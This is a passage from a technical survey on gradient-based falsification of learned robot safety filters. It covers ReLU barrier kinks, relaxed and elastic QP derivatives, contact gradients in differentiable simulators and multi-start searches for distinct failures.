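Suppose a ReLU network approximates $-0.20v^2$ by straight lines that meet at 0, 2, 4 and 6 m/s. The slope is −1.2 between 2 and 4 m/s and −2.0 between 4 and 6 m/s. At 3 m/s and $h = 2$, the action's derivative with respect to speed is −1.83 with the ReLU network and −1.56 with the smooth function. The derivative of −1.83 is correct for the ReLU filter as long as the speed stays between 2 and 4 m/s, and it suggests that the filter always brakes harder at a higher speed.

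At 4 m/s this is false. With the wall 5.2 m away, the filter brakes at 1.67 m/s² just below 4 m/s and at 1.0 m/s² just above. Above the kink, $h$ appears to respond more strongly to braking, so the filter calculates that less braking is needed. If two cars slow down through this kink and one is faster by a small amount $\delta$, the faster car reaches 4 m/s later by $\delta$ divided by 1.0 m/s² and brakes weakly for that much longer. By the time both are below 4 m/s, this effect alone has increased the difference between their speeds to $1.67\delta$. Backpropagation through a simulation with fixed steps misses the increase, because at each step it treats the current piece as permanent.

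Kinks can also make a filter unsafe without any sign of it in the gradients. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad h = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|,$$

with no limit on $u$. Wherever $h$ has a gradient, $u$ affects $h$ with a factor of 1 or −1, so some action always meets the barrier condition. The trouble is at the corner $(0, 1)$. Just to the right of it, the filter needs $u$ to be about −5 or lower, while just to the left it needs about 5 or higher. Each correction pushes the state across the kink, where the opposite correction applies. Meanwhile $x_2$ keeps growing and the state leaves the claimed safe set.

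A single-state search that relies on automatic differentiation finds no counterexample here, because the condition fails only on the kink. A rollout shows the failure within one step. Zhang and colleagues handle such points with an exact condition that also covers where linear pieces meet.

### Filters that switch

A filter that switches to a backup controller has a similar problem with timing. Suppose the car starts 50 m from the wall at 10 m/s and brakes fully once $h = d - 0.20v^2$ reaches zero. It cruises for 3 seconds, switches at 20 m and needs 25 m to stop, so the margin is −5 m. In general the margin is $-0.05v^2$, so at 10 m/s its true derivatives are −1 with respect to speed and 0 with respect to starting distance. Backpropagation holds the switching step fixed and gives −8 and 1. The search would move the start closer to the wall, which makes the car switch earlier but leaves the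 margin unchanged. The tester can add the derivative of the switching time by hand, or average over random perturbations to smooth the jump.

### Relaxing the solution

One repair is to differentiate a slightly softened version of the QP. Tracy and Manchester (2024), in *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method*, start from the condition that a constraint can push only when it holds with equality. They replace it with

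$$\mu_i\,(a_i^\top u - b_i) = \kappa$$

for a small positive $\kappa$. Every constraint then pushes a little at all times, and pushes harder as the action approaches it. This is the effect of a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises to infinity at the edge of the allowed set.

The method first solves the QP accurately, and the simulated robot takes the resulting action. The method then takes a few Newton steps to the relaxed solution and calculates the derivatives there.

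For the car at 3 m/s with $\kappa = 0.01$, the relaxed solution compares with the exact one as follows.

| Distance (m) | Exact action (m/s²) | Relaxed action (m/s²) | Exact derivative by nominal action | Relaxed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (inactive) | 0 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 4.8 (borderline) | 0 | −0.10 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 3.8 (active) | −0.83 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.014 |

The relaxation replaces the derivative's jump from 1 to 0 with a smooth transition. At the borderline, the relaxed derivative is 0.5 for any $\kappa$, and the relaxed action differs from the exact action by $\sqrt{\kappa}$. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the action more accurate but narrows the transition.

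Relaxation can also give a nonzero gradient with respect to the sensor error when the brakes are saturated. The filter requests an action of −2.04 m/s², and a second small QP can represent the brake limit by finding the closest action to −2.04 that is at least −2. The exact derivative of this QP's solution with respect to the requested action is zero. Relaxing the QP with $\kappa = 0.01$ makes that derivative 0.40, so the derivative of the final action with respect to the sensor error is about 0.33 instead of 0. The sign is correct, because a sensor that reads too high makes the car brake less. However, 0.33 is not the true local derivative, and the relaxed derivative shrinks as the requested braking goes further past the limit.

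Tracy and Manchester show the same effect on a simulated block resting on a table. An optimiser searched for the upward force that would give the block a chosen acceleration. When it started with a force too weak to lift the block, it made no progress because the exact gradient was zero. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it found the right force from every starting value they tried. This is close to what a falsifier needs, although their experiments include no learned barrier function or safety filter.

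### Slack variables and elastic programs

Relaxation needs some action that satisfies all the constraints, and an infeasible QP has none. A filter with a slack variable $\varepsilon$ avoids this problem. With a squared penalty, it minimises

$$(u - u_{\text{nom}})^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma} \quad \text{subject to} \quad au \ge b - \varepsilon.$$

When the constraint is active and the brakes are not saturated, the solution is

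$$u = u_{\text{nom}} + \frac{a\,(b - a u_{\text{nom}})}{a^2 + \gamma}.$$

The extra $\gamma$ in the denominator also prevents the blow-up at low speed. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the derivative with respect to $h$ is 3.4 at 0.1 m/s instead of 25, and at 4 m/s it is almost the same as without $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ also changes the action. At 0.1 m/s and $h = 0.06$, the original filter brakes at 1.0 m/s² and the softened one at 0.14 m/s². Unless the robot's own filter has the same slack, a crash found with the softened filter may not happen on the robot.

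A linear penalty, by contrast, leaves a feasible QP's solution unchanged if it is steep enough. Tracy and Manchester use this type in their "elastic" QP, which always has a solution and takes 5–20% longer to solve than the original. The required steepness depends on the multiplier. In the low-speed example the multiplier is 25 (with Tracy and Manchester's convention of halving the quadratic cost), so with a penalty coefficient of 10 the filter would violate a condition that the brakes can meet, and the car would brake at 0.4 m/s². The hybrid framework also uses slack. Under mild conditions, its solution to an infeasible QP provably has the smallest possible violation and, among all solutions with that violation, the lowest original cost.

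In *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning*, Bambade, Schramm and colleagues (2024) built QPLayer around a similar idea. If the constraints conflict, QPLayer shifts them by the smallest amount, measured in sum of squares, that makes the problem feasible, then solves the shifted QP. The shift is zero if the problem is already feasible. QPLayer can differentiate both the solution and the shift, and it returns the usual derivative where one exists and a least-squares generalisation elsewhere.

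A tester who applies this to a filter should choose carefully which constraints can shift. In the sensor example, if both the barrier condition and the brake limit can shift, the closest feasible QP makes the saturated car brake at about 2.02 m/s², which is harder than the real car can brake. The action then has a gradient that looks useful but is computed for a car with stronger brakes.

The solution is to keep the actuator limits hard and soften only the barrier condition. In *ELASTIC ODYN*, Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026) let the user choose which constraints to soften. Their solver uses squared penalties, and its differentiable layer calculates derivatives from the optimality conditions of the penalised problem, whether or not the original problem is feasible. They checked these derivatives against finite differences in about 800 comparisons, covering ordinary, nearly degenerate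 and badly scaled QPs. The average relative error stayed below 3.4 parts per million. But they kept only comparisons in which the perturbations left the set of active constraints unchanged, so the test excluded the kinks that cause trouble in a rollout.

Papatheodorou and colleagues also compared their layer with QPLayer on a simulated four-legged robot. The optimiser had to estimate the robot's mass, centre of mass and contact limits from forces, and all the initial problems were infeasible. Their layer computed much more accurate gradients, but it converged at about the same rate as QPLayer and its final accuracy was only slightly better. Small gradient errors apparently didn't matter much. On a standard collection of hard QPs, their elastic solver failed on 3.9% at medium accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the elastic version of the solver behind QPLayer. At high accuracy their solver failed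 more often, on 15.5% compared with 10.7%. All these experiments were simulations, and none tested a safety filter.

One criticism of Tracy and Manchester's method is that its gradients reflect the smoothing rather than the true sensitivity of the constrained problem. This matters when the true sensitivity is informative. But in the sensor example the true sensitivity is zero, and an elastic program with a hard brake limit also returns zero. Only smoothing the brake limit gives a nonzero gradient for the search to follow.

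The slack provides a separate signal. With the brakes saturated, it equals $0.2v - h$, the negative of the residual $r$. A search can raise it by starting the car faster or closer to the wall, but this approach would not help with the sensor error. A sensor that reads too high lowers the slack that the filter calculates, so raising the slack would lead the search to readings that are too low, which make the car brake harder. As with the residual, a large slack doesn't prove that the car will crash.

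### Smooth activations and custom backward passes

A ReLU barrier has to be repaired inside the network, for example by replacing each ReLU with a softplus. In the piecewise-linear car example, using $\ln(1 + e^{2z})/2$ in place of $\max(0, z)$ gives $h$ a second derivative between about −0.34 and −0.46, compared with −0.4 for the quadratic. It also lowers $h$ by 10 cm at 3 m/s and 29 cm at 4 m/s, so the filter brakes earlier. A sharper softplus would keep $h$ closer to the original, but the second derivative would consist of narrow spikes at the kinks.

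This error doesn't arise if the designers train and deploy the filter with smooth activations, because the tester then differentiates the network that the robot uses. For a filter that already contains ReLUs, the tester should keep the original network in the forward pass and use the smooth one only for the missing second derivatives. At 3 m/s and $h = 2$, this changes the derivative of the action with respect to speed from −1.83 to −1.59, close to the smooth function's −1.56.

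This technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as images, altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attack runs the real defended network on the forward pass, then replaces the part without a useful gradient with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. But when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was many times less effective or failed altogether.

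In falsification, the forward pass determines whether a run ends in a violation, so an inaccurate backward pass can slow the search or make it miss a failure, but can't produce a false one. The same applies to relaxed and elastic derivatives, provided the simulated robot still takes the exact filtered action.

The crudest approximation treats the filter as the identity and passes the gradient straight to the nominal action. This restores the gradient along the direction that an active constraint blocks, but it ignores how the filter's output depends on the state, which badly distorted the car's gradient. A relaxed QP is a better substitute.

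### Repairs tested in policy training

Walter and colleagues compare these repairs most directly. They trained policies through two safeguards. One projects an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one, like the filter QP. The other, the ray mask, pulls every action towards the centre of the safe set by a factor that depends on the distance to the set's edge. If the actuators allow −2 to 2 and the safe range is −1 to 1, the linear ray mask halves every action. It maps an unsafe action of 1.5 to 0.75 with a derivative of 0.5, whereas projection maps it to 1 with a derivative of 0. However, the mask also changes safe actions, for example from 0.8 to 0.4.

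The experiments used verified safe sets rather than a learned barrier function, with ten random seeds for each setting. The training algorithm, SHAC, differentiates through short windows of the simulation. The table gives the average return over the runs that didn't get stuck (higher is better) and the number of runs that did.

| Safeguard during training | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Household energy system |
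|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8 (1 stuck) | −157 (0) | −114,164 (1) |
| Projection | −8 (2) | −333 (0) | −89,167 (0) |
| Linear ray mask | −8 (0) | −251 (0) | −8,793 (0) |

The pendulum has a single actuator, so projection removes the whole gradient whenever it intervenes. Walter and colleagues attribute the increase in stuck runs to this, though a change from one run in ten to two is weak evidence. The harm is clearer on the quadrotor, where both safeguards lowered the return. Both raised it in the energy system, and Walter and colleagues suggest that noise made the original gradients unreliable there and that weaker gradients stabilised the training.

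They then tried several modifications:

- The penalty on corrections brought projection level with training without a safeguard, and reduced the stuck pendulum runs from two to one.
- Replacing the ray mask's derivative with the identity closed the gap on the quadrotor. But two pendulum runs, one quadrotor run and two energy runs got stuck, compared with none for the unmodified mask.
- A hyperbolic version of the mask changes safe actions less and moves unsafe ones close to the edge. It gave worse policies than projection on the two balancing tasks. With the penalty added, it produced the best result of any safeguard on the quadrotor and no run got stuck.

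Projection made training on the pendulum about five times slower and the ray mask about ten times slower.

A falsifier can't use all of these fixes. Replacing projection with a ray mask would test a different filter, and a penalty that encourages safe proposals works against a search for failures. The identity derivative can be used because it changes only the backward pass. Its mixed results suggest that having a gradient in every direction is not enough if many of those directions are wrong.

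### When the search finds nothing

A masked gradient can stall the search before it finds any failures, so a faulty filter gives the same result as one without faults and looks safe.

The same problem arose in research on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing or wrong, vary randomly, or vanish or explode in very deep computations. Attacks adapted to these problems broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The defended networks still made mistakes, but earlier attacks missed them because they had no useful gradient to follow.

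They list five warning signs, each of which suggests a check for a filter:

| Warning sign for a classifier | Check for a safety filter |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Compare the search with a single large gradient step from the same starts |
| Attacks without gradients beat those with them | Run a black-box search with the same limits on starts and disturbances |
| Unlimited changes don't always succeed | Allow a disturbance that must cause a crash, such as a push stronger than the car's brakes |
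| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses | Simulate many random runs from the region the search covered |
| A larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate | Raise $w_{\max}$ in steps and see whether the search finds more failures |

The third check is easy to run. If a push stronger than the brakes can counter doesn't lead to a crash, something is wrong with the search, the gradient or the simulator.

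Passing all five checks does not prove that the gradient is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the checks, which researchers had begun to treat as sufficient, miss some cases of obfuscation, particularly in defences that add random noise.

The tester can also look for masking directly by checking that finite differences agree with the gradient over a range of step sizes. In the sensor example, a 1 cm change confirms the zero gradient, but a 50 cm change leads to a crash. Papatheodorou and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the finite difference varied with the step size, which makes sense when checking code, but a falsifier should investigate those states.

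The tester can also record how often the filter was saturated, infeasible or borderline in each rollout, and how much gradient reached each disturbance. If most of the gradients for a disturbance were zero, the search hardly tested it, however many iterations it ran. Finally, the tester can plant a fault, for example by adding a constant to $h$ so that the claimed safe set becomes too large, and run the search again. Finding the planted fault shows at least that the search's gradients can lead to a crash of that kind. If the search misses it, then finding no crash with the original filter is little evidence that the filter is safe.

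## Contact and the simulator's gradient

Contact between bodies can mask a gradient even when the filter's own derivatives are exact. How much this matters depends on whether the contact is the failure itself or an event leading to it.

A search for collisions doesn't need a contact gradient. The car's distance from the wall changes smoothly with the starting state and the disturbances until impact, where the search can stop. The tester only has to switch off contact between the car and the wall, so that the car rolls through, as in the full-braking example, and the distance can become negative.

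A walking robot is a harder case because its feet may strike the ground several times between a push and the fall it causes, and the backward pass has to go through each footfall. The backward pass also has to go through contact when a robot hand drops a glass or a delivery robot bumps a crate into a person. Even a humanoid that only has to keep clear of people has this problem, because it has to walk.

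### How simulators compute contact

Penalty contact models let bodies overlap slightly and push them apart with a stiff spring, so the force grows with the overlap. MuJoCo, a widely used robot simulator, computes contact forces by solving an optimisation problem, but a deeper overlap still allows a larger force.

Complementarity models forbid overlap. If $\phi$ is the gap between two bodies and $\lambda$ the force between them, the solver looks for a motion with

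$$\phi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \phi\lambda = 0.$$

The bodies can push on each other only when the gap is zero, just as a constraint in the filter QP can affect the solution only when it is active. Further conditions describe friction. Many of these simulators solve for the total impulse over a time step instead of the force at each instant.

Impulse models are the simplest contact models. When the simulator detects a collision between two bodies, it changes their velocities instantly, for example by reversing the velocity at which they approach each other.

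In their basic form, these models produce no force until the bodies touch. Suppose the delivery robot passes 20 cm from the crate, and the margin is the distance from the crate to a person. Moving the robot's start by a millimetre doesn't move the crate, so the gradient is exactly zero, even though starting the robot 25 cm to one side might send the crate into the person.

### What goes wrong at impact

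Contact can also give a derivative with the wrong sign. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a point that bounces off a surface without gravity. Suppose the point starts at height $q_0$ metres, moves down at 1 m/s and bounces back at the same speed. It reaches the surface after $q_0$ seconds, so its height after 2 seconds is $2 - q_0$, and the correct derivative with respect to $q_0$ is −1.

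Now simulate this in steps of 0.1 s, reversing the velocity once the point is below the surface. If that takes $n$ steps, the final height is

$$q_0 - 0.1n + 0.1(20 - n) = q_0 + 2 - 0.2n.$$

Automatic differentiation treats $n$ as fixed and returns +1.

| Starting height (m) | Steps until below the surface | Simulated final height (m) | Exact final height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
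| 0.58 | 6 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| 0.62 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

As $q_0$ increases, the simulated height follows a sawtooth, rising until $n$ increases by one and then dropping by 0.2 m. Between $q_0 = 0.55$ m and $q_0 = 0.65$ m it falls by 0.10 m overall, which is correct, but the derivative is +1 at every starting height in the table. Smaller time steps make the teeth smaller without changing their slope. The derivative is wrong because, as with a filter that switches to a backup controller, the program leaves out the change in the time of the event. A simulator can correct this by calculating the time of impact within the step and differentiating that time as well.

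With a penalty model, smaller steps do help, because the spring force changes continuously. But realistic contact needs very small steps. Without damping, a spring stiff enough to stop a foot landing at 1 m/s within 1 mm would push it back off the ground after about 3 ms. MJX, a version of MuJoCo that can return derivatives, takes 2 ms steps by default, so the whole impact lasts one or two steps. In each step, an extra 0.1 mm of overlap changes the foot's velocity by 0.2 m/s. These large effects mostly cancel when the bounce is simulated in many small steps, but they may not in one or two. Paulus and colleagues simulated throwing objects onto a surface and found large fluctuations in MJX's gradient of the throwing distance. The errors grew with the stiffness, the impact speed and the step size.

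Complementarity models avoid the stiff spring, but their exact derivative describes only the current contact mode (separated, sticking or sliding). If a foot presses on the floor with 100 N and the friction coefficient is 0.6, the foot sticks as long as the sideways force stays below 60 N. At 40 N, the derivative of its sliding speed with respect to the force is zero, although another 25 N would make the foot slip and perhaps make the robot fall. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiffContact* that such a derivative gives an optimiser no direction towards slipping or lifting off.

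Switching to a better simulator doesn't easily solve these problems. In *Ostrich*, Kučera and Zimmermann (2026) surveyed six differentiable simulators and report that none gave clean gradients through stiff contact with a box. The type of failure depended on the contact solver. They have an interest in this result because they offer their own simulator as an alternative. Their simulator solves hard contact at time steps of around 0.1 s and differentiates the solution implicitly. In one test at a contact boundary, its gradient differed from finite differences by at most 0.02%. They tested it on trajectory optimisation for a wheeled robot, where long steps are a great advantage. Long steps suit a safety filter less well, since a filter that updates 50 times a second would act five times within one 0.1 s step.

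### Averaging derivatives and averaging outcomes

Randomised smoothing is a common response to jumps and flat regions. It replaces a function $f$ with its average under random perturbations,

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + w)\big], \qquad w \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

which is smooth even where $f$ jumps. The search then follows the slope of $\bar f$. *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that this slope is biased on purpose, so the search settles at an optimum of the smoothed function, which may not be an optimum of the original.

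There are two standard ways to estimate the slope from $N$ simulated runs. A first-order estimate averages their derivatives, and a zeroth-order estimate averages their outcomes, weighted by the perturbations:

$$\hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N f'(x + w_i), \qquad \hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{w_i}{\sigma^2}\big(f(x + w_i) - f(x)\big).$$

For a smooth function, both have the slope of $\bar f$ as their expected value. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) showed how contact can make the two expected values differ, and later work on contact gradients builds on its analysis.

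Their basic example is a step function. Let $f$ be 1 if a robot's foot catches on a kerb and 0 if it clears it, and let $x$ be the height of the kerb minus the height of the foot. The derivative of $f$ is zero everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it doesn't exist. A random perturbation almost never lands exactly there, so every sampled derivative is 0 and so is their average, however many samples the tester takes.

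The averaged outcome does have a slope. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is the Gaussian density at the step:

$$\bar f'(-0.1) = \frac{1}{0.1\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-1/2} \approx 2.42.$$

Raising the kerb by 1 cm therefore makes a catch about 2.4 percentage points more likely. The zeroth-order estimate gives the same result. About 15.9% of the perturbations exceed 0.1, and their weight $w/\sigma^2$ averages 15.25. The rest contribute nothing, so the estimate is $0.159 \times 15.25 \approx 2.42$.

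The bouncing point shows the same difference. Every derivative is +1, so averaging them over random starting heights also gives +1. Averaging the outcomes over a range wider than the teeth gives a slope of about −1, which is correct. So a tester who smooths a jump with random perturbations has to use the outcomes in the estimate, not only their derivatives, whether the jump comes from contact or from the filter.

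### Jumps that look smooth

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the average derivative correct in principle, but estimating it accurately may take a great many samples. If the step in the kerb example becomes a ramp 1 mm wide, the derivative on the ramp is 1,000, and a perturbation has about a 0.24% chance of landing there. The expected value of the first-order estimate is still 2.42, but with 100 samples there is a 78% chance that none lands on the ramp and the estimate is zero. If one does, the estimate is 10.

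Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is hard to notice because when all 100 derivatives are zero, their measured variance is also zero, so the estimate looks very precise. The true variance grows as the ramp gets narrower. Simulators often smooth friction with a similar ramp, and narrowing it makes the motion more realistic but the gradient harder to estimate.

Even without a jump, stiffness can make first-order estimates too noisy to use. In one of Suh and colleagues' experiments, an optimiser chose 200 forces to apply to a block so that it would push another block to a goal. The first-order estimate did better with a soft contact spring ($k = 10$), but the zeroth-order estimate did better with a stiff one ($k = 1000$). First-order search also stalled in a flat region when the task was to throw a ball past a wall, and it still missed many balls when the task was to hit them with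 a paddle.

Zeroth-order estimates can have high variance. In the kerb example, 100 samples give an estimate of 2.42 with a standard error of about 0.6 for a single input. Suh and colleagues' bound on the variance doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, but it grows with the number of time steps and the number of inputs at each step. A falsifier that chooses a disturbance at all 500 steps of a run would therefore need many rollouts for each update. Suh and colleagues mix the first-order and zeroth-order estimates, giving more weight to the one with the lower variance and shifting weight to the zeroth-order one when the two disagree too much.

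Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* They confirmed that first-order estimates fail near jumps, but found that the limit on disagreement had to range from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. Their replacement, which worked on all the tasks with one setting, compares the spread of the outcomes with the spread of the derivatives. If the outcomes vary a lot but the derivatives hardly vary, this suggests a jump, and the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate. In the kerb example, about 16% of the outcomes differ from the rest and all the derivatives are zero, so the test would detect the problem.

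Onoda and colleagues also trained two simulated walking robots with contact 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. Weighting the two estimates by their variance alone, separately at each time step, gave the best results, and an explicit test for jumps wasn't needed. So in realistic walking, noise may be a bigger problem than bias. But this evidence comes only from training policies for two robots.

Unlike training, a failure search can stop once it finds a failure. If catching the kerb makes the robot fall, 16% of the perturbed runs in the example are failures, so the tester doesn't need to estimate a slope. Smoothing is more useful when the jump comes well before the failure, such as when a stumble leads to a fall only if a push follows.

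### DiffMJX

Paulus and colleagues repair the gradients of penalty contact in two ways. First, their simulator, DiffMJX, adapts its time steps. It computes each step with two numerical methods of different accuracy and uses the difference between the results to estimate the error. If the error is too large, it repeats the step with a shorter step size, so it takes short steps during impacts and long ones otherwise. For a bouncing cube, this reduced the gradient error by several orders of magnitude for the same computing time. Second, they smooth the parts of the collision detection that caused errors by switching between cases, such as a cylinder lying flat or tilted.

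Short steps can't give a gradient before contact, so the other repair adds small contact forces between bodies that are close but not touching. In the simulation itself, these forces would make a walking robot hover above the floor. Paulus and colleagues therefore use them only in the backward pass. The robot moves under the original forces, and the program differentiates the modified ones along that motion. They call this "contacts from distance". A falsifier could use the resulting gradient to find which way to move the delivery robot to hit the crate, provided the crate is within range of the artificial forces.

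Paulus and colleagues did not search for failures in any of their experiments. In one, they estimated the size of a real 10 cm cube from 550 recorded throws. With a reasonable first guess, ordinary MJX with smoothed collision detection came within about 5% of the true size, but it stalled or barely improved when it started from 6 or 14 cm. The artificial forces fixed these bad starts, and the adaptive steps made the estimate more accurate. But with a first guess of 14 cm, the simulated cube overlapped the table so much that DiffMJX needed tiny steps, and they had to abort those runs.

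The other experiments tested movement planning. In one, a simulated hand with 39 muscle–tendon units had to swap two balls. Planning with gradients solved this reliably, while a planner that tried 1,024 random plans at a time did not. Gravity already keeps the balls in contact with the hand, so the artificial forces weren't needed, but they were essential in a tennis task where the ball at first missed both the racket and the catching hand. The random planner nearly succeeded at that task as well.

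The gradients were slow to compute. The ball-swapping run took 2.9 hours without the artificial forces and 6.4 hours with them, plus more than 2 hours to compile the program each time, while the random planner took 35 minutes. Paulus and colleagues say that finite differences work well for fewer than about ten parameters, so a tester who varies only the starting state of a simple robot may not need DiffMJX. They also found the artificial forces unhelpful for grasping, because from a distance the fingers' combined forces push the object away. A search for starting states in which a hand fumbles an object could have the same problem.

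### Bundled Contact Gradients

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, smooth the motion only at hard impacts. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to run, jump, fight and dance. When the force on a contact exceeds 400 N, which is more than the robot's weight, the program does the following:

1. Make ten copies of the robot and shift the position and velocity of the limb in contact slightly in each, with standard deviations of 1 cm and 2 cm/s.
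2. Simulate all ten copies with the same action for one control step, which consists of four physics steps.
3. Average their states, use the average to choose the next action, and simulate the ten copies for one more control step.
4. Continue the run from the new average.

The backward pass goes through all ten copies, so it averages their derivatives. Aditya and colleagues acknowledge that first-order estimates like this can't generally recover the effect of a jump. They avoid jumps by using the smooth contact model from *DiffSim2Real* (2024), which scales each contact force by $1/(1 + e^{-\kappa d})$, where $d$ is the overlap (negative for a gap). At their highest setting, $\kappa = 300$, the factor rises from 5% to 95% over about 2 cm, if $d$ is in metres. The 1 cm perturbations are large enough to sample much of that range. If the rise took only 1 mm, all ten copies would usually miss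 it.

Training with the bundles needed less than a tenth of the samples to reach rewards similar to those of PPO, a standard algorithm that uses no simulator derivatives. SHAC, which differentiates through short windows, stalled without the bundles. After transfer to MuJoCo, the bundled policies tracked the reference motion more closely on three of the four tasks, and they ran on a real robot. These results are about training. Nobody seems to have used the bundles to look for failures, which would involve derivatives with respect to a push or a starting pose instead of the policy's weights.

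A tester would also have to change the method, because averaging the copies alters the simulated run. If a foot slips in five copies and sticks in the other five, the filter would act on the average, a half-slip that may not be physically possible. A safer version would simulate the ordinary run and use the copies only to calculate its gradient, although no experiment shows how well this works.

*DiffContact* separates the two passes in this way for complementarity contact. Kim and colleagues simulate hard contact but differentiate a relaxed version, in which friction and the contact force change gradually between sticking, sliding and separation. This gives the sticking foot in the earlier example a nonzero derivative towards slipping, which relaxing only the contact force would not. The relaxation resembles the one that Tracy and Manchester apply to a QP. Kim and colleagues tested their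 method on trajectory optimisation and policy learning. With 100,000 simulated samples and under two minutes of training, they obtained a trotting policy that worked on a real four-legged robot. *DiffContact* may be the most promising of these methods for a falsifier, because many falls begin with a slip.

### Failures caused by soft contact

When a method softens the simulated contact itself, the search may exploit the softening and return crashes that wouldn't happen on the real robot.

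The smooth contact model can push on a foot that hasn't touched anything. The table shows how strong this effect is 1 cm above the ground, along with results from Aditya and colleagues, who trained policies at three values of $\kappa$ and then ran them in MuJoCo. Each row covers five runs of each of the four motions. The last column shows how much deeper the feet sank into the ground in the training simulator than in MuJoCo.

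| $\kappa$ | Force factor at a 1 cm gap | Falls in MuJoCo | Extra foot penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 20 of 20 | 10.6–13.5 mm |
| 100 | 27% | 16 of 20 | 8.1–10.8 mm |
| 300 | 5% | 0 of 20 | 2.9–3.4 mm |

These policies learned to move on soft ground and fell on harder ground. Conversely, a robot whose policy and filter work on hard ground may fall on soft ground, and a falsifier would report this as a failure of the filter. A foot might also trip over a kerb that it cleared by a centimetre. Soft contact can hide failures too, for example by cushioning a landing that would knock over the real robot.

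Smoothed friction causes errors that build up more slowly. If friction rises in proportion to sliding speed and reaches its full strength only at 1 cm/s, nothing can stand still on a slope. A robot that needs 40% of the available friction to stay in place slides at 4 mm/s, or 24 cm in a minute. Over a long enough horizon, it could slide off a ledge, and the search would record a fall that would not have happened with real friction.

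Artificial forces that appear only in the backward pass can't create such failures, and neither can a relaxed derivative of the filter. But MuJoCo's ordinary contact is also somewhat soft, so a crash found with DiffMJX still needs checking. The tester should replay every candidate without the artificial smoothing and with stiffer contact and shorter time steps, keeping the policy, filter, starting state and disturbances the same.

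A real failure can disappear in such a replay if it depends on exactly how a foot or a corner lands. The thrown cube shows how sensitive contact can be. When Paulus and colleagues fitted its size, mass, friction and contact settings together, the average error of the predicted trajectories fell only from about 0.32 to 0.26. They attribute this partly to slightly chaotic motion, in which a tiny difference at the start can change the path after one corner hits the table. A better test is therefore to replay each candidate many times with small random changes and record how often the robot fails. If the robot falls in 60 of 100 replays, that is good evidence of a weakness in that region, even if the original run is not among the 60.

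## Turning one gradient into many distinct failures

Replaying a crash with small random changes tests one weakness and leaves any others undiscovered. Gradient descent has a similar limitation, because it moves downhill from its starting point and stops at the first low point it reaches. Take a drone flying along a corridor in a steady crosswind $w$, measured in standard deviations of the usual wind. Even with the filter running, each unit of $w$ carries the drone one metre to the right. The right wall is 3 m away and the left wall 4 m, so the margin is

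$$m(w) = \min(3 - w,\; 4 + w).$$

A search that starts in still air always raises $w$ until the drone hits the right wall. A search finds the collision with the left wall only if it starts below $w = -0.5$, where the drone is already closer to that wall.

### Many starts

The simplest remedy is to search from many random starting points. If the tester draws them from the usual wind distribution, 31% lie below −0.5, so ten starts all miss the left wall only 2.5% of the time. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel. But finding a failure that is reached from only one start in a thousand would take thousands of starts.

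In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) trained a barrier function for a quadrotor balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables. They searched the edge of the claimed safe set for individual states where no allowed action meets the barrier condition. Each search started from 500 states, half random and half from the previous search, and moved them along the edge for 20 gradient steps, pulling them back onto it after every step. Training never finished with a single state per search. It took 2.5 hours with 10 states and 1.9 hours with 50 or 100, but 11 hours with 500 because sampling states on the edge is slow.

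In the trained filter, some action met the condition at 99% of randomly sampled edge states. The shortfall averaged 1.75 at the rest, but a longer gradient search found a state with a shortfall of 15.19, so random sampling had greatly understated the worst case.

Projecting the disturbances onto their bounds can make the results more similar, because the worst disturbance is often at a bound. In the car example, searches from different starts would all end with the steepest allowed slope throughout.

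Quasi-Newton methods such as L-BFGS-B speed up each search by estimating the margin's curvature from recent changes in its gradient. L-BFGS-B also keeps the disturbances within their bounds. Suppose the margin curves 100 times as sharply in one disturbance as in another. Gradient descent with a step small enough for the sharp direction needs about 460 iterations to get 99% of the way to the minimum in the flatter direction, while a method that uses the correct curvature gets there in one step. The curvature estimate is unreliable where the filter's gradient jumps. A faster search also usually finds the same failure as a slower one from the same start.

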